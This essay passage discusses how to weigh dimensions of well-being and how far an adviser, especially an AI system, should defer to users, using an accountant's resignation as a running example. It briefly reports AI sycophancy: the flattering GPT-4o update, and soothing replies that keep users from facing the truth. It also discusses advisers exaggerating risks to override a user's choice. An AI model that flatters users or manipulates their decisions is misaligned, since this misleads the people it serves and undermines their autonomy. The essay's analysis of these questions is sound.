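A lack of enjoyment does the least damage of the five when the weights come from people's choices, and the second most when they come from life satisfaction. So a person with little enjoyment is better off than a person with little security by the choice weights, but worse off by the life-satisfaction weights. The sample is small enough that the ranking based on life satisfaction could be due to chance, but the difference between the two weights for enjoyment almost certainly isn't.

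Neither set of weights is clearly better. The people who made the choices were imagining lives they weren't living, while the people who rated their own lives may have grown used to what they lacked. Both sets depend on what people approve of, so the index can't serve as a fully independent check on people's ratings. If a researcher takes the weights from life satisfaction ratings, she is partly checking those ratings against themselves.

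A third method is to ask people to rate lives other than their own. In *Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions*, older people in Flanders rated descriptions of imaginary lives on an 11-point scale. Raising income from €1,500 to €2,700 added about 1.1 points, and raising it further added little. Rating imaginary lives reduces the effect of people adapting to their own circumstances, but the weight given to each dimension of well-being still comes from ratings.

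The most ambitious attempt is by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, including pleasure, freedom, morality and other people's welfare. Then they asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between imaginary options that differed in a few of these aspects, and inferred from the choices how much each one mattered. For small changes in a person's life:

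change in well-being ≈ the sum, over all aspects, of weight × change in that aspect

Suppose security has a weight of 3 and freedom a weight of 2, and that resigning would lower the accountant's security by 2 points and raise her freedom by 2. Her well-being would change by −6 + 4 = −2, so resigning would be a mistake. If we swap the weights, her well-being would change by −4 + 6 = +2, so she should resign.

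Happiness and life satisfaction got large weights, but aspects related to family, security, morality, meaning and freedom of choice got weights at least as large. This suggests that people want more than to feel good. An index built entirely from preferences can therefore look a lot like an objective list.

Benjamin and colleagues think it is better to choose the weights using people's stated preferences than to rely "paternalistically" on experts. They admit that their main assumption, that stated preferences are an unbiased measure of true ones, is "surely wrong". But they suggest that a calm choice between imaginary options may show the preferences people would like to have, and that these may be a better guide to welfare than the preferences people act on.

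However, their main estimates pool everyone's answers. If the accountant cares far more about freedom than most Americans do, her index score will reflect priorities that aren't hers. Working out her own weights in full would take an enormous number of questions. Five items with four levels each allow 1,024 different lives, and with 136 items the number of different lives has 82 digits.

An objective-list theorist could escape the circle by defending a set of weights with philosophical arguments, without asking anyone what they prefer. She would then have to explain to the accountant why security matters more than he or she thinks, even though list theorists disagree about what belongs on the list. With better measurement, the adviser would know more about what will happen if the accountant resigns, but still wouldn't know whose weights to use.

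### How far should an adviser defer?

Most writers who disagree about this are thinking of governments, which can forbid things. The same reasons for deferring to people also apply to an adviser, even though an adviser can usually only talk.

Haybron and Tiberius think governments should follow people's settled values about their own welfare, even if well-being is objective, because respect for people requires it. Under this view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, a government should promote pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for an Aristotelian.

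An adviser who took this view would ask the accountant what makes her life go well. If she has always put financial security first, the adviser should point out that resigning now conflicts with that, even though she wants to hear something else. If independence matters more to her, the adviser should help her leave, even if he thinks she underrates security.

Hersch objects that it is often hard to tell which values are about a person's own welfare. The accountant, for instance, may want to resign partly to set her children an example. Hersch also argues that the view adds little if governments apply it only to goods that every theory accepts, such as health, because every theory would then support the same policies. These are good objections to using people's values as evidence of what is good for them, but they are weaker against the argument from respect, which doesn't depend on people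 being right.

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose influencing people's choices, without taking away any options, to make them better off "as judged by themselves". For instance, an employer can enrol workers in a pension automatically and let them opt out. Similarly, an adviser could suggest that the accountant write her resignation letter tonight and decide on Monday whether to send it, though she would still be free to send it tomorrow.

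She may judge the matter differently at different times. Tonight she would say that resigning makes her better off. By Monday, after adding up her bills, she may think it was a disaster, and in a year she may be glad she did it. An adviser who wants her to be better off by her own judgement still has to choose which of these judgements to follow.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden rejects attempts to correct people's preferences. He argues that economists should address citizens directly instead of imagining that they are advising a benevolent ruler. On this view, people have an interest in being free to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable and they can't justify them. The accountant asked for encouragement, so she should be able to get it, and she should also be able to get a blunt second opinion from someone else.

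Sugden's view is attractive here because the woman seeking advice is an adult and knows better than the adviser how miserable her job is. But choosing between advisers helps her less if she mistakes flattery for an honest opinion, as many of the participants in Cheng's experiments did.

Arneson would allow much more interference. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) describes how Arneson gave up a desire theory of well-being for an objective-list theory, then defended hard paternalism, which overrides even a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good. A driver who knows the risks and still refuses to wear a seat belt is choosing voluntarily but unreasonably, and Arneson thinks the law may require him to wear one.

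Arneson also argues from fairness, saying that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". Some people are much better than others at making decisions, partly because of their genes and upbringing. Paternalistic laws do little for good choosers but can do a lot for bad choosers, who tend to have worse lives to begin with.

Arneson gives three reasons to limit interference with people's choices. Autonomy is itself on the list of goods, so interfering with someone may do her more harm than good. Laws can't be tailored to each person, so they will restrict many people who don't need them. And if a government singles out people who choose badly, it stigmatises them.

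Suppose that keeping her job would add 5 to the accountant's well-being through security. If making her keep it would subtract 3 through lost autonomy, interference would leave her better off by 2, but if it would subtract 7, she would be worse off by 2. Arneson's first limit therefore depends on how much autonomy counts, which is the same problem of weights.

An adviser can't make her stay, but could refuse to help with the letter or exaggerate the risks. A friend who knows her well has little reason to hold back because of Arneson's second limit. That limit matters more for an AI system that gives similar advice to millions of people, because its advice affects them almost as indiscriminately as a law does. The third limit would also apply to a system that sorted its users into good and bad choosers.

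The 2026 critique argues that the first limit is inconsistent with the rest of Arneson's theory, under which something can benefit a person regardless of her attitude to it. Arneson defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals that a person adopts "after reflective scrutiny". Her considered approval is therefore part of the good that is supposed to protect her from interference. According to the critique, this brings back the endorsement requirement that Arneson rejects. The philosopher Joseph Raz avoids the difficulty by defining autonomy in terms of mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options.

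Arneson could reply that one item on a list can involve a person's attitudes even if the others don't. Friendship involves affection, but that doesn't mean health does. The critique finds a similar reply too formal, but it seems to me a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency. It doesn't strengthen the limit, though, because a large enough gain in security would still justify overriding the accountant.

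The critique's own proposal, conditional objectivism, is that a good on the list contributes to a person's well-being unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. If the accountant thinks it over for a month and still sees no value in security for herself, losing it isn't in itself bad for her. The adviser could still warn her how a lack of money would affect the things she does value. Much depends on whether her rejection is rational or just stubborn, and someone has to judge that.

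### What should an AI adviser aim at?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role rather than users' preferences, partly because preferences change and conflict. The accountant prefers to hear tonight that she is right, but next spring she may wish someone had warned her. On their view, a tool for formatting letters should format her letter, while a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, which presumably includes mentioning that three months' savings won't last long.

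Similarly, we don't think a doctor is good just because her patients leave happy. People may judge better when agreeing on a general standard than when hoping for a particular answer. But they still have to approve the standard, and they could all be wrong about it too. They might also disagree about whether a good assistant offers criticism nobody asked for.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and companies could keep the present approach as the default. Users could also choose the role the system plays. The table applies the three roles to the accountant.

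| Role | What the accountant might get |
|---|---|
| Concierge, which carries out requests | A well-written resignation letter |
| Collaborator, which thinks with the user | Help in working out how many customers she needs to cover her bills |
| Coach, which challenges the user when it matters | The opinion that she should find those customers before resigning, with reasons based on her own goals |

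To answer the charge of paternalism, Anderson and colleagues propose that when the system disagrees with the user, it should explain why in a sentence or two and let her overrule it or switch roles. They concede that the default settings and mode names would still steer people.

They also explain why ratings of single responses can't produce such a mode. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each soothing reply may be reasonable by itself, so a rater who judged it alone would not mark it down, but weeks of such replies can keep the user from facing the truth.

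Three training signals have been proposed as better than approval ratings. The easiest to use is a score for each response based on features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a person to live with uncertainty. A harder option is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user. The hardest is to compare whole conversations by whether people later felt regret or saw their situation more clearly. Researchers would have to check the easier signals against real outcomes before relying on them.

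Critics may say that follow-up questions are unreliable and invade people's privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and want users to opt in to it. They point out that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which can have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody checks.

Another weakness of an opt-in mode is that the people who most need a coach may not choose one. The accountant wants to hear that she is right, so tonight she would probably pick the concierge. The mode would work better for someone who chose the coach months ago, much as people hire a personal trainer because they know they will want to skip the gym.

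Regret could also be a misleading target. The accountant will know if she resigns and her business fails, but if she stays, she will never learn whether it would have succeeded. Mistakenly resigning may therefore cause her more regret than mistakenly staying, so a system trained to minimise regret might advise too many people to stay where they are.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should look beyond single decisions to the effects of using AI for months or years. It divides well-being into four parts: thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and a person's identity and sense of agency. The accountant may get excellent advice about her job and still lose confidence in her own judgement if she takes every later decision to the same system. Ratings wouldn't reveal this if she was pleased with each answer.

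Denton and colleagues draw a warning from the systems that recommend videos and posts. The designers of these systems first aimed for clicks and likes, then for "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the platform. But people also keep using things they are addicted to. A company that judged its well-being mode by how many users came back could make the same mistake.

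Better long-term measures are hard to get. Researchers can ask people to keep diaries or interview them repeatedly, but not on the scale that developers need for training. It is also hard to tell whether an AI system's behaviour caused what later happens to someone. If the accountant is miserable next year, the cause could be the advice or something else, such as a recession. Randomly assigning people to different versions of a system, as Kirk and colleagues did, would show the versions' average effects, but not whether the advice made her miserable.

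Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare a system serves, over what period and according to which values. They don't want to replace users' preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare. Stating these choices would let outsiders criticise the weights, but developers would still have to choose them.

AI companies have already made some of these choices in their published rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as what they want now. It treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. It also rules out white lies, warns against paternalism, and tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Under these rules, Claude shouldn't tell the accountant that her plan is sound if it has assessed the plan as unsound, but it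 should help with the letter if she decides to go.

OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, lead to much the same answer. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's models should act like a high-integrity human assistant and help users "make their own best decisions". They should avoid steering people towards an agenda, but should try to understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend because it sets a standard for a role, although OpenAI wrote the standard itself.

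Both sets of rules leave the decision to the accountant without requiring the system to agree with her. This approach is more deferential than Arneson's theory would require, but less accommodating than giving her the encouragement she asked for.

Written rules don't guarantee that a system will follow them. OpenAI published this version of its rules in February 2025, two months before it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.
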